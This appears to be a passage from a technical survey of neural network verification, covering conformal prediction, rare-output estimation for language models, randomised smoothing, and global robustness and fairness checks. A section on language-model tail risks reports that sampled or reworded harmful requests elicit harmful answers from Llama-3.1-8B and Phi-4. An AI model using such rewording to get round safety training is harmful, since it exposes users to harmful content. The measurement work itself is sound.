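At VNN-COMP 2025, the tool NNV included a method based on conformal prediction. According to Kaulen and colleagues, this method scales better to large networks and inputs than NNV's other methods but provides only probabilistic guarantees.

Conformal prediction starts with a guess at the set of possible outputs, which may come from a simpler model. The program then draws m new random inputs and gives each a score that measures how far its output lies from the guess. It sorts the scores and enlarges the set to cover outputs up to the ℓ-th smallest score. One more input from the same distribution is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 places in the ranking, so its output falls inside the enlarged set with probability at least

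ℓ/(m + 1).

With m = ℓ = 999, this is 99.9%. If the enlarged set contains only safe outputs, a new random input produces a safe output with at least that probability. A poor guess does not invalidate the guarantee, but it makes the set larger and the property harder to establish.

The 99.9% is an average over all the samples the program might have drawn. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) explains that the coverage for any one sample is random. With 999 inputs, the coverage falls below 99.9% in about 37% of runs (0.999⁹⁹⁹ ≈ 0.37). A user who wants 99.9% confidence in a single run can claim only about 99.3% coverage, the same figure as for 1,000 passed tests.

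The guarantee also does not limit how far the remaining outputs lie outside the set, so they could be slightly or catastrophically wrong. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) derives extra conditions on the system's geometry and density under which high coverage implies that the computed set is close to the true one.

A region can contain a counterexample and still pass a conformal check. This may explain why real counterexamples contradicted some of NNV's CIFAR-100 answers in 2025. If the conformal method produced those answers, they could be correct as statements about random inputs, but the competition requires them to hold for all inputs. SobolBox, another entrant that year, searches with evenly spread sample points and local optimisation. Its developer describes its positive verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound".

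### Rare outputs of language models

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the preceding text. If it always outputs the token with the highest score, it is a classifier with one class per token. No verifier can yet prove a property of a large language model for all prompts, so researchers instead estimate the probability that the property fails.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested estimation methods on language models with one, two and four layers and 48,262 possible tokens. They defined eight distributions of random text and chose output tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. To measure the true probabilities, they ran each model on 4.3 billion random texts. They limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs, too few for plain sampling to find most of these outputs even once.

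One approach is importance sampling, which draws texts from a different distribution that makes the target token more likely. Each success is weighted by its text's probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the new one, so a text that is a million times more likely under the new distribution counts as one millionth of a success. The other approach collects the model's internal activations, splits each into two uncorrelated parts and recombines the parts across samples. Treating the parts as independent turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

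Importance sampling gave the better estimates, but it requires finding texts that trigger the output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash. Finding an input with a given hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

Their ranking also depended on the scoring. Many estimates were zero, which their score could not handle, so they corrected each method's output with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, introduced a score that accepts zeros and applied multilevel splitting to the activations. When the score penalised underestimates and overestimates about equally, multilevel splitting did best on two models and tied on the third. When the score penalised underestimates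 more heavily, the recombination method did better because it tends to overestimate. Safety auditors might reasonably prefer that error. Both methods rely on assumptions about how activations are distributed, so neither gives a guaranteed limit.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, calculate means, covariances and higher-order statistics layer by layer from the weights, without sampling. They estimated probabilities near two in a million with a relative error below 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 plain samples. The networks had random weights and Gaussian inputs, and extending the method to trained networks remains an open problem.

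Chatbots usually pick tokens at random according to their scores, so the same prompt can produce both safe and harmful answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating the probability of a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. The method alters the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, samples from the altered model and reweights the results. It needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, but it requires access to the weights and a second model to judge which answers are harmful.

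Testing each request only once can miss harmful answers. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When it generated 10,000 random answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Even if only one answer in a million were harmful, a service with a million requests a day would produce one harmful answer a day on average.

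### Whether a failure rate can express safety

Engineers already work with failure rates, such as civil aviation's conventional limit of about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Webb and colleagues argue that most applications have some acceptable level of risk, and that a manufacturer needs to know how robust an imperfect network is. In one experiment, they trained a digit classifier to withstand changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. The failure probability also fell for changes of up to 0.2, but for changes of up to 0.3 it began to rise after about 20 rounds of training, which a yes-or-no test might not have shown.

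A low failure probability does not rule out an easy attack, because an attacker does not choose inputs at random. Consider a linear classifier for a 784-pixel image with a margin of 392, where changing any pixel by ε lowers or raises the margin by 1, depending on the direction. An attacker who knows the harmful directions can change the class by moving every pixel slightly more than ε/2. If each pixel instead changes by an independent random amount, drawn uniformly between −ε and ε, the effects mostly cancel. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for sums of random numbers, then puts the failure probability below 10⁻⁴². The classifier would meet any realistic limit p and still be easy to fool. A better estimator would not help, because the estimate is already correct. Webb and colleagues accept that, against an effective adversary, the distance to the nearest counterexample may matter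 more than the failure probability.

The result also depends on the chosen distribution. If the inputs to the two-input classifier follow a Gaussian distribution around (1, 0) with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each coordinate, its failure probability is at most 0.012%, compared with 0.96% for the uniform distribution on the square. Engineers can measure the distribution of sensor noise, but they have to guess the distribution of questions people will ask a chatbot. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from test prompts to a whole deployment, on the assumption that future prompts will resemble past ones. Small differences in wording can matter a great deal. Angell and colleagues used another model to reword each harmful request 25 times, without designing the rewordings to trick the target model. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the most harmful rewording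 raised Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

A low failure rate also does not establish whether a particular decision is safe, which is the question Huang and colleagues asked in 2017. A deterministic classifier gives the wrong answer every time it receives an input from the failing part of the region. A local robustness proof rules that out for every input it covers, while a failure rate only measures how often such inputs should occur. That can be enough for random disturbances with a known distribution, but not for an attacker who can choose the input.

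## Certificates from random noise: randomised smoothing

Random noise can provide a guarantee even against an attacker, but only for a classifier that decides by voting over noisy copies of its input. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) builds such a smoothed classifier from any base classifier by adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel. The smoothed classifier outputs the class that the base classifier gives most often to the noisy copies. Earlier work had derived guarantees for this construction, but they were looser than necessary.

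### From a probability to a distance

Suppose the base classifier gives class A to noisy copies of an image x with probability at least p, where p is above one half. The theorem states that the smoothed classifier then outputs A at every input within an L2 distance of

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

from x. Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal random number is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function. If A gets half the votes, the radius is 0. At 97.7% it is 2σ.

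The theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier, so the proof looks for the worst possible one. An attacker who moves the image by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. Points that lie further along the direction of movement gain more probability. A therefore loses the most votes if the base classifier outputs B everywhere beyond a flat boundary at right angles to the movement, and A everywhere before it. Along any single direction the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, so a boundary that leaves A with probability p is at a distance of σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from x. After the move, the boundary is closer by d, and A's probability is

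Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ).

This is above one half as long as d is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p). Any other base classifier with the same p keeps at least as many votes for A. For the flat boundary, the class changes just beyond R, so nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone. Equivalently, smoothing gives any base classifier a score, Φ⁻¹(p), with a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ.

The formula also explains why the linear classifier at the end of the previous section was so easy to fool. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation ε on each of its 784 pixels, it fails with a probability of about 8 × 10⁻⁴⁵. Φ⁻¹ converts even this tiny probability into a radius of only 14ε. The attack moves every pixel by slightly more than ε/2, so its L2 length is just over 28 × ε/2 = 14ε.

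### How many samples a radius takes

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it in three steps:

1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as A.
2. Run it on a much larger set of fresh copies, usually 100,000, and count how often it outputs A.
3. Compute a lower confidence limit for p from the count. If the limit is above one half, return A and the radius. Otherwise, abstain.

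If σ = 0.5 and all 1,000 noisy copies get class A, then p is at least 0.001^(1/1000) ≈ 0.993 at 99.9% confidence, by the same calculation as for 1,000 passed tests. Φ⁻¹(0.993) is about 2.46, so the radius is about 0.5 × 2.46 = 1.23. If ten of the copies get another class, the lower bound on p falls to 0.976 and the radius to 0.99.

The certified radius grows slowly with the number of samples. Even if the classifier gives every noisy copy the same label, 10,000 copies give a radius of 1.60 and 100,000 give 1.91. However robust the classifier is, 100,000 samples can certify a radius of at most about 3.8σ, so large radii need strong noise.

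### An ordinary property with statistical evidence

Randomised smoothing proves local robustness of the smoothed classifier for every input within the radius, including the one an attacker would choose. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes smoothing as converting a probabilistic separation of classes under noise into a deterministic guarantee over an L2 ball. Unlike a limit on the failure rate, a smoothing certificate allows no bad inputs in the region, but it may itself be wrong, with a probability of at most 0.1% at the usual setting. This error can come only from an unlucky draw of noise during certification, which an attacker who later chooses the perturbation cannot influence.

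Hu and colleagues consider even this error rate unacceptable for security-critical uses, and object that lowering it takes many more samples. The second objection seems overstated, because when all samples agree, doubling their number lowers the error probability from one in a thousand to one in a million at the same radius. With the original 1,000 samples, lowering the error probability to one in a million reduces the radius from 1.23 to 1.10.

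The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, as the two-input example from the first section shows. With σ = 0.5, about 1.6% of the noisy copies of (1, 0) get class B, so p is 0.984 and the smoothed classifier is robust within an L2 distance of 1.07 from that point. The base classifier changes class at a distance of 0.85 and outputs B at the origin, which is a distance of 1 away. The smoothed classifier outputs A at the origin because about 63% of the noisy copies there get class A. If B is the correct class at the origin, smoothing has introduced an error.

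At prediction time, the smoothed classifier also has to estimate its vote from a finite sample. Cohen and colleagues' procedure abstains when the vote is too close. With 100 noisy copies of each ImageNet photograph, it took 0.15 seconds per photograph and abstained on 12% of them. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius cannot change the majority, but may be able to make the procedure abstain by bringing the vote close to even.

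### Certified accuracy on photographs

An ImageNet photograph has 150,528 input values. At σ = 0.5, a typical noisy copy is at an L2 distance of about 194 from the original, a hundred times further than the radii that smoothing certifies. Classifiers trained only on clean photographs do badly on such noisy copies, so Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifier, a 50-layer residual network, on noisy images. Smoothing it gave a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5 and 37% at radius 1. A radius of 1 allows 1,000 input values to change by 8 grey levels each.

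*Denoised Smoothing* (2020) avoids retraining the classifier by putting a denoising network in front of it. The theorem still applies because the denoiser and the classifier together form a single base classifier. Poor denoising lowers p, and therefore the radius, but cannot invalidate the certificate.

*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) uses a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate images by removing Gaussian noise in many small steps, so they are already trained for this task. The method finds the step that corresponds to noise of strength σ and uses the model to estimate the clean image in one go. Classifiers did better on these one-step estimates than on images denoised through all the steps. Carlini and colleagues suspect that each further step adds fresh noise, which can only destroy information about the original.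 Using one step also takes hundreds of times less computation.

The denoised image differs from the original by σ times the error in the estimated noise. With strong noise, the denoiser may even add an object of the wrong class. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, fine-tune the classifier on denoised images but leave out those it no longer assigns to the original class. They update only 1% of its parameters. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, do nearly the opposite. They search for the noise that, once denoised, most misleads the classifier, and train on the resulting images.

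The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet at four L2 radii. The accuracy column shows the radius-1 model's accuracy on unperturbed images.

| Source | Test images | Accuracy | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 500 | 57% | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 1,000 | 77.1% | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
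| Jang and colleagues, 2024 | 1,000 | 77.0% | 71.9% | 60.1% | 39.4% | not reported |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 100 | 79% | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

The 2025 figures are the highest but also the least certain. With 100 test images, a result of 64% is compatible with a true value from about 54% to 73%, so it does not establish a lead over the method of Jang and colleagues. On the same 100 images, the method of Carlini and colleagues with a fine-tuned classifier certified 59%, so the net gain at radius 1 is five images. Smoothing's lead over Lipschitz networks is much clearer, as the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt, whose certificates have no sampling error, reaches 22.4% at radius 1.

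### Time and accuracy

Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one photograph. The CIFAR-10 classifier that Carlini and colleagues use, including its denoiser, processes 825 images per second on a data-centre GPU, so certifying one image with 100,000 noisy copies takes about two minutes. Certifying the whole test set of 10,000 images would take 14 days for each noise level. Hu and colleagues point out that most evaluations of smoothing cover at most 1,000 images because certification is so slow.

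In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) try to avoid most of these runs. They approximate the network's last hidden layer by a linear function around the image, calculate how the noise spreads to the scores, and sample from a simple distribution fitted to the result. They report higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and speed-ups of up to 494 times on small devices. But their confidence limit accounts for sampling from the fitted distribution and not for error in the fit, so the certificates depend on the fit being accurate, an assumption that standard smoothing does not need. A network whose scores are flat near the image and change sharply further out would look stable in the linear approximation, even if much of the noise lands where the class is different.

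Smoothing also makes the classifier less accurate. Without smoothing, the ImageNet classifier in the 2022 work correctly classifies 88.6% of clean photographs. Smoothing lowers this to 77.1% for the model used at radius 1 and 60.0% for the one used at radius 2. A small σ preserves accuracy but limits the radius. With σ = 0.25, even 100,000 unanimous samples cannot certify a radius of 1.

### Why L∞ regions are out of reach

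An L2 ball of radius R contains the L∞ ball of radius R/√d, where d is the number of input values. For an ImageNet photograph √d is 388, so a certificate at L2 radius 1 covers changes of up to two thirds of a grey level in every value. Covering eight grey levels would need an L2 radius of 12.2. With 100,000 samples, that would require σ to be at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white.

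On smaller images the conversion is less damaging. The fine-tuned CIFAR-10 classifier from 2022 has a certified accuracy of 65.5% at L2 radius 0.5, which covers 2.3 grey levels in every value. This is close to the 66.0% that α,β-CROWN proved at two grey levels for Kaulen's best network. The smoothed classifier is also more accurate on unperturbed images, at 91.2% against 83.5%, although it was trained on extra data. At eight grey levels α,β-CROWN does better, with 35.5% proved. Smoothing would need a radius of 1.74 to cover eight grey levels, and the best result that Jang and colleagues list at the smaller radius of 1.5 is 30.4%.

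Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might suit other distances. Three papers in 2020 gave largely negative answers for L∞:

- Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, prove that for a large class of noise distributions, with independent noise on each pixel, the largest certifiable L∞ radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. Gaussian noise already achieves this rate. Uniform noise within a cube does worse, at 1/d.
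- Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, allow any noise distribution that works for all base classifiers. On 99% of the pixels, the typical size of the noise must grow in proportion to √d times the L∞ radius, so in large images it eventually drowns out the content.
- *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) reaches a similar limit for every method that uses only the probability of the correct class under noise. The result leaves room for methods that use more information about the base classifier.

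For L2 regions, the effect of dimension is less clear. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites an upper limit on the L2 radius that contains a factor of 5/√d and concludes that the radius shrinks as images grow. But the limit also contains the typical length of the noise, which for Gaussian noise is about σ√d, so the factors of √d cancel and the limit is about 5σ for any image size. Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images can tolerate a larger σ, because neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information and the noise on them averages out.

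### Network size, compared with symbolic verification

In 2019, exact verifiers had not scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations, and smoothing was the only certified method that worked on full-size ImageNet photographs. Symbolic verifiers have since partly caught up. In the 2025 competition that Kaulen and colleagues describe, α,β-CROWN solved every VGG16 instance, some of which let only a few pixels change, but it still struggled with much smaller vision transformers. Carlini and colleagues use smoothing to certify a combined denoiser and transformer with 857 million parameters, for regions in which every pixel can change.

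This difference in scale arises because a symbolic verifier has to analyse every layer, while smoothing only runs the network. Smoothing's certification time therefore grows in proportion to the time the network takes to run.

A symbolic proof applies to the network as trained, which needs only one run per decision. A complete verifier can also return a counterexample, whereas a failed smoothing certificate does not show whether one exists. Smoothing certifies only that a decision stays constant within an L2 ball. Property 3 of the ACAS Xu networks concerns a box of distances, angles and speeds. Reluplex could check this box directly, while smoothing would have to cover it with balls and replace the tested network with a vote over noisy copies of each input.

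## Properties that compare several inputs: global robustness and fairness

A proof of local robustness covers only the region around one image. The verifier would therefore have to run on every input a deployed classifier receives, and α,β-CROWN can take minutes on a single image. Global robustness instead compares all pairs of nearby inputs in a single property.

A hyperproperty is a property that relates several runs of a program. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci et al., 2024) treats global robustness and fairness as hyperproperties over two runs of the same network. A counterexample to either property is a pair of inputs, neither of which shows a violation on its own.

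### All pairs of nearby inputs

Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, use a definition with two tolerances. A network with output s is (ε,δ)-globally robust over a region Ω if

for all x and x′ in Ω with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε: |s(x) − s(x′)| ≤ δ,

where the distance is L∞. The output s can be the score of one class or the margin.

The two-input classifier from the first section is simple enough to check by hand. At its steepest, its margin changes by 22 per unit when both inputs move in the worst directions. If each input changes by at most 0.01, the margin changes by at most 0.22, so the classifier is (0.01, 0.22)-globally robust over all inputs. Such changes cannot alter any decision with a margin above 0.22, even on untested inputs.

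A Lipschitz constant also covers all pairs of inputs, but it limits the change in output in proportion to the distance between them. The (ε,δ) version allows a steep change as long as the change is small. A network whose score jumps by 0.01 within a millionth of a unit has a Lipschitz constant of at least 10,000, but it may still be (0.1, 0.02)-globally robust.

### Why class labels alone do not work

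The simpler requirement that any two inputs within distance ε get the same class is too strong on a connected input space, because only a classifier that always gives the same answer can meet it. If a classifier uses two classes, A and B, we can walk from an input of class A to one of class B in steps shorter than ε. The class must change at some step, and the two ends of that step violate the property. Making ε smaller doesn't help, because the walk can always use shorter steps. In the two-input classifier, for example, (0.08, 0) belongs to A and the nearby input (0.07, 0) belongs to B.

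According to Athavale and colleagues, the first verifiers for such properties avoided the decision boundary by grouping inputs by their categorical features and comparing only pairs within a group. This rules out any change of class caused by continuous inputs alone, so it cannot express robustness. Another proposal adds a class, "undecided", which the network outputs when its two highest probabilities are too close.

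Athavale and colleagues require stability only where the network is confident. Classifiers usually turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives class i the probability

e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(sₙ)).

The confidence is the highest probability the network assigns to any class. The property holds for a threshold κ if x and x′ get the same class whenever the confidence for x is above κ and x′ is within ε of x. Inputs near a decision boundary no longer count as counterexamples if their confidence is at most κ.

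With two classes, the confidence depends only on the size m of the margin and equals 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). For changes of up to 0.01 per input, the two-input classifier's margin can move by 0.22, which gives a threshold of about 55.5%. For changes of up to 0.1, the margin can move by 2.2 and the threshold rises to about 90%. Athavale and colleagues use binary search to find the lowest threshold at which a network passes. A user can then tell from the confidence of each new answer whether a small change could have reversed it, without running a verifier.

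The threshold is hard to compare between networks. Multiplying all the scores by 10 leaves every decision unchanged, but it raises the two-input classifier's threshold at ε = 0.01 from 55.5% to about 90%. A network that never reaches the threshold also passes, because the property then applies to none of its inputs.

With more than two classes, the confidence depends on all the scores. Scores of 2, 0 and 0 give a confidence of 79%, while 2, 0 and −10 give 88%, although the margin is 2 in both cases. Because the verifiers they considered did not support softmax, Athavale and colleagues enclosed it in linear pieces and proved a limit on the error.

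### Two copies of one network

A verifier can check a relational property as an ordinary query by treating two copies of the network as one larger network. This construction, called self-composition, comes from program verification. The combined network takes x and x′ as inputs and computes both outputs. The input condition requires x and x′ to be close, and the output condition compares the two outputs.

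Some verifiers accept only a fixed range for each input, so they cannot express a limit on x′ − x directly. The user can instead use x and the difference d = x′ − x as inputs, let d range from −ε to ε, and add a first layer that computes x + d for the second copy of the network.

The resulting query is much harder than a local robustness query. It has twice as many inputs and neurons, and the region is no longer a small neighbourhood, so many more neurons are unstable. Using two copies of the network also causes a difficulty that appears even with a single ReLU. If two inputs to the ReLU lie between −1 and 1 and are at most 0.1 apart, their outputs also differ by at most 0.1. But each copy's output lies between 0 and 1, so a verifier that bounds the copies separately can only conclude that the outputs differ by at most 1.

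Linking the inputs recovers only part of the lost precision. With the linear relaxation from the section on α,β-CROWN, the first output can be as high as 0.5(x + 1), and the second can be as low as 0 when x′ is 0. At x = 0.1, the relaxed outputs can therefore differ by 0.55. This happens because the relaxation allows one copy's output to be too high and the other's too low at almost the same input.

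Bounding the difference directly solves this problem. The two ReLU properties that LipSDP uses imply that if two inputs differ by d, their outputs differ by an amount between 0 and d. Here d lies between −0.1 and 0.1, so the output difference does too. This bound is exact and requires no splitting.

In larger networks, a verifier carries these differences from layer to layer. The weights of a layer apply to differences just as they do to values, and the biases cancel. For a ReLU whose input difference d lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the output difference Δ satisfies

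l(u − d)/(u − l) ≤ Δ ≤ u(d − l)/(u − l).

RaVeN, an earlier tool that Fukuda and colleagues build on, uses these two lines. It also keeps ordinary bounds for each copy, because they are sometimes enough to determine the output difference. For example, if a neuron's input is negative in both copies, the output difference is 0.

### Splitting on the difference

These lines are still too loose when errors from several neurons add up. Take the sum of the first two hidden neurons in the two-input classifier, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and let the inputs change by d₁ and d₂, each between −0.1 and 0.1. The neurons' input differences are d₁ + d₂ and d₁ − d₂, both between −0.2 and 0.2. The upper lines add up to

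0.5(d₁ + d₂) + 0.1 + 0.5(d₁ − d₂) + 0.1 = d₁ + 0.2,

so the sum changes by at most 0.3. The true limit is 0.2.

Fukuda and colleagues' tool, SABRE, applies branch and bound to the signs of the differences. If d₁ + d₂ is at least 0, the first neuron's output rises by at most d₁ + d₂. If d₁ + d₂ is at most 0, the output cannot rise. Splitting both neurons this way gives four cases. When both differences are positive, the sum rises by at most 2d₁, which is at most 0.2. The other three cases also stay within 0.2, so the bound becomes exact.

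Ordinary branch and bound would split on whether a neuron is active in one copy. The same neuron in the other copy stays undecided unless its input range determines whether it is active. In a tiny network from Fukuda and colleagues, splitting a neuron in one copy bounds the output difference between −0.15 and 0.15, while splitting on the difference between the neuron's two copies raises the lower bound to −0.067.

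SABRE is incomplete because it splits only on differences, as Fukuda and colleagues acknowledge. For example, the output of the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.05) always lies between 0 and 0.05, so two outputs never differ by more than 0.05. But if the input rises by 0.1, knowing the sign of the difference only establishes that each ReLU's output rises by between 0 and 0.1. No further split on signs can rule out the first rising by 0.1 while the second stays the same, which would change the network's output by 0.1. Splitting on whether each neuron is active or inactive would rule this out.

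For each subproblem, SABRE uses a linear programming solver to find the largest and smallest output difference. If these are not within δ and the solver's input pair is spurious, SABRE estimates from the dual of the linear program which split would tighten the bound most. BaBSR does the same for ordinary neurons.

### Solved problems and time

Fukuda and colleagues ran SABRE on 817 problems. SABRE calls RaVeN first and branches only where RaVeN fails, so the table counts the problems each method solved beyond those RaVeN solved. They also tested two methods that split neurons in one copy. One chooses its splits from the copies alone, and the other also considers the differences. The time listed for SABRE is how much of the time limit it used on average.

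| Benchmark | Neurons | Problems | RaVeN | SABRE, extra | Splitting one copy, extra | SABRE's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 305 | 230 | 42 | 67 | 12 / 9 | 21% of 7 min |
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 54 | 23 / 27 | 23% of 10 min |
| MNIST, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 27 | 6 / 8 | 66% of 10 min |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 28 / 31 | 47% of 30–120 min |
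| Traffic signs | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 33 | 24 / 23 | 39% of 30–120 min |

Together, RaVeN and SABRE solved 319 problems, or 39%. RaVeN alone solved 115, typically within seconds on the smaller networks. On ACAS Xu, SABRE needed about 86 seconds and 116 subproblems on average. This is slow compared with α,β-CROWN, but α,β-CROWN's usual queries involve only one copy of the network.

On some networks, SABRE gains more from splitting differences than from its rule for choosing which difference to split. When Fukuda and colleagues had it choose differences at random, it still solved 44 extra problems on ACAS Xu and 44 on the fully connected MNIST network, well ahead of both methods that split one copy. On CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, it solved only 8 and 9 with random choices, so the selection rule accounts for most of the gain there.

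On CIFAR-10, the methods that split one copy did better than SABRE, but only for the closest pairs. At ε = 1/256, they each solved 16 extra problems and SABRE solved 5. At ε = 3/256, they each solved 4 and SABRE solved 8. Fukuda and colleagues attribute the result to the CIFAR-10 network's many unstable neurons and to the small differences at low ε, which make splitting on the signs of those differences less useful.

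In these image experiments, "global" robustness covers only a small region. The region Ω is a box of 2/256 to 12/256 per pixel around one seed image, and the pairs inside it are 1/256 to 3/256 apart. A proof covers every such pair in the box but, like a local robustness proof, gives no guarantee for a different photograph. Only the ACAS Xu problems cover regions with an operational meaning, and they have only five inputs. No tool discussed here has proved global robustness over all images of a realistic size, except through a Lipschitz constant.

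Better treatment of the two copies also helps with confidence-based properties. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) introduces TwoSafe, a tool that builds on an algorithm for comparing networks and uses a linear programming solver. With a limit of two hours per problem, the earlier tool of Athavale and colleagues often returned spurious counterexamples. Whenever TwoSafe proved a property that the earlier tool had reported as violated, manual inspection showed that the counterexample was spurious. The paper attributes this to the earlier tool's coarser approximation. The approximation of softmax is probably responsible, because that tool runs on Marabou, which can treat ReLUs exactly.

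### Fairness

A lender may want to know whether two applicants who differ only in a protected attribute, such as gender or race, always get the same decision. If x_s is the protected attribute and x_n stands for everything else, the global fairness property is:

for all x and x′ with x_s ≠ x′_s and ‖x_n − x′_n‖ ≤ ε: class(x) = class(x′).

With ε = 0, the two applicants differ only in the protected attribute. A useful classifier can satisfy this version, for example by ignoring the attribute, because the attribute is discrete and no continuous path connects its values. With ε > 0, the boundary problem returns, since two applicants with almost the same income can fall on opposite sides of the limit.

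Consider a network that approves a loan when

10·ReLU(income − 0.3) + 0.2g − 2 > 0,

where income is scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and g is a protected attribute with value 0 or 1. Applicants with g = 0 need an income above 0.5, and those with g = 1 need more than 0.48. At an income of 0.49, the margin is −0.1 for g = 0 and 0.1 for g = 1, so the first applicant is refused and the second approved. A two-copy query finds this pair by sharing the income between the copies and setting g to 0 in one and 1 in the other.

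Athavale and colleagues also apply their confidence threshold to fairness. The attribute shifts the margin by 0.2, so it cannot reverse a decision made with more than 55% confidence. The loan network therefore counts as fair at a threshold of 55%.

Excluding low-confidence decisions is easier to defend for robustness than for fairness. Every useful classifier has a decision boundary, where tiny input changes unavoidably affect the output. But the loan network's decisions need not depend on g at all, and an applicant refused because of g has the same complaint whatever the network's confidence. The confidence threshold excludes exactly the applicants whom g affects, so it is better used to measure the size of the unfair region than to justify ignoring it.

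The property also does not rule out indirect discrimination. It always holds if g is removed from the inputs, even if the network then relies on a postcode that predicts g almost perfectly. Comparing pairs of applicants does not measure approval rates for whole groups, which depend on how the applicants are distributed.

Athavale and colleagues tested their Marabou-based tool on four networks trained on public data sets and reported both proofs and counterexamples for robustness and fairness. TwoSafe's developers found that this tool can report spurious pairs of inputs, so a reported case of discrimination needs to be checked by running the real network on both inputs. Proofs of fairness don't need this check because the method is sound.

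Monotonicity, which is closely related to fairness, requires that a larger input never give a smaller output. For example, widening a database search should never lower the estimated number of matches. Tools have verified this property on working database models. The VNN-COMP benchmark NN4Sys includes it, along with limits on prediction error, for networks that estimate query sizes and choose video quality. In 2026 α,β-CROWN proved all 194 of the benchmark's instances, on networks with 33,000 to 37 million parameters. Most of these networks have few inputs, up to 308.

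### What the specification language could not say

Until 2026, the competition's standard format, VNN-LIB 1.0, had no way to state such properties directly. It assumes one network with one input and one output. According to *The CAISAR Platform*, a specification sets a range for each input and output and compares outputs with one another. It cannot relate an input to an output, apply one network twice or pass one network's output to another.

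Benchmark authors worked around this by changing the network. LinearizeNN compares an aircraft-taxiing controller with a linear model of it, so the permitted output depends on the input. Its proposers added connections that copy the inputs to the output layer. A power-grid benchmark builds the physical constraints, including sines and cosines, into the network as extra layers.

CAISAR, an open-source platform from the French research institute CEA-List, automates this workaround. Users write properties in a language based on Why3, a platform for verifying ordinary programs. A property can apply several networks, combine their outputs and do arithmetic on the inputs. CAISAR then builds a single network that performs the whole calculation and sends it to existing verifiers such as α,β-CROWN, PyRAT or Marabou. In one example, the outputs of two networks must differ by at most 0.125 whenever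 their five inputs are all between 0 and 1. A company might want to check this after compressing a network to fit smaller hardware.

All the verifiers timed out on that example. In another example, where one network feeds its output to a second, PyRAT and nnenum timed out after an hour, and Marabou's Python version rejected the property, probably because it had found a counterexample.

Merged networks can be harder to verify even when the mathematics barely changes. The ACAS Xu networks take inputs scaled to a standard range, and CAISAR can add this scaling to the network so that engineers can write their properties in feet and radians. PyRAT proved six of the ten properties on the usual version, but with the scaling included it proved two and timed out on the rest. CAISAR's developers attribute the slowdown to their translation, which handles each input separately, whereas verifiers expect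 whole arrays. The effect depends on the tool, since nnenum took about as long with the scaling as without it on most properties, though it crashed on three.

*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gives two further objections to merging. First, the merged file is not the network the user will deploy. Second, a verifier that receives one large network cannot share bounds between the copies inside it, because nothing in the file marks them as copies. The verifier would also have to identify which neurons correspond before it could track their differences, as RaVeN and SABRE do.

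VNN-LIB 2.0 lets a query declare several networks and state that one is equal to another, or isomorphic to it, which means that they share a structure. The global robustness of a network f with one input and one output takes three statements:

- f has input X and output Y.
- g is equal to f and has input X′ and output Y′.
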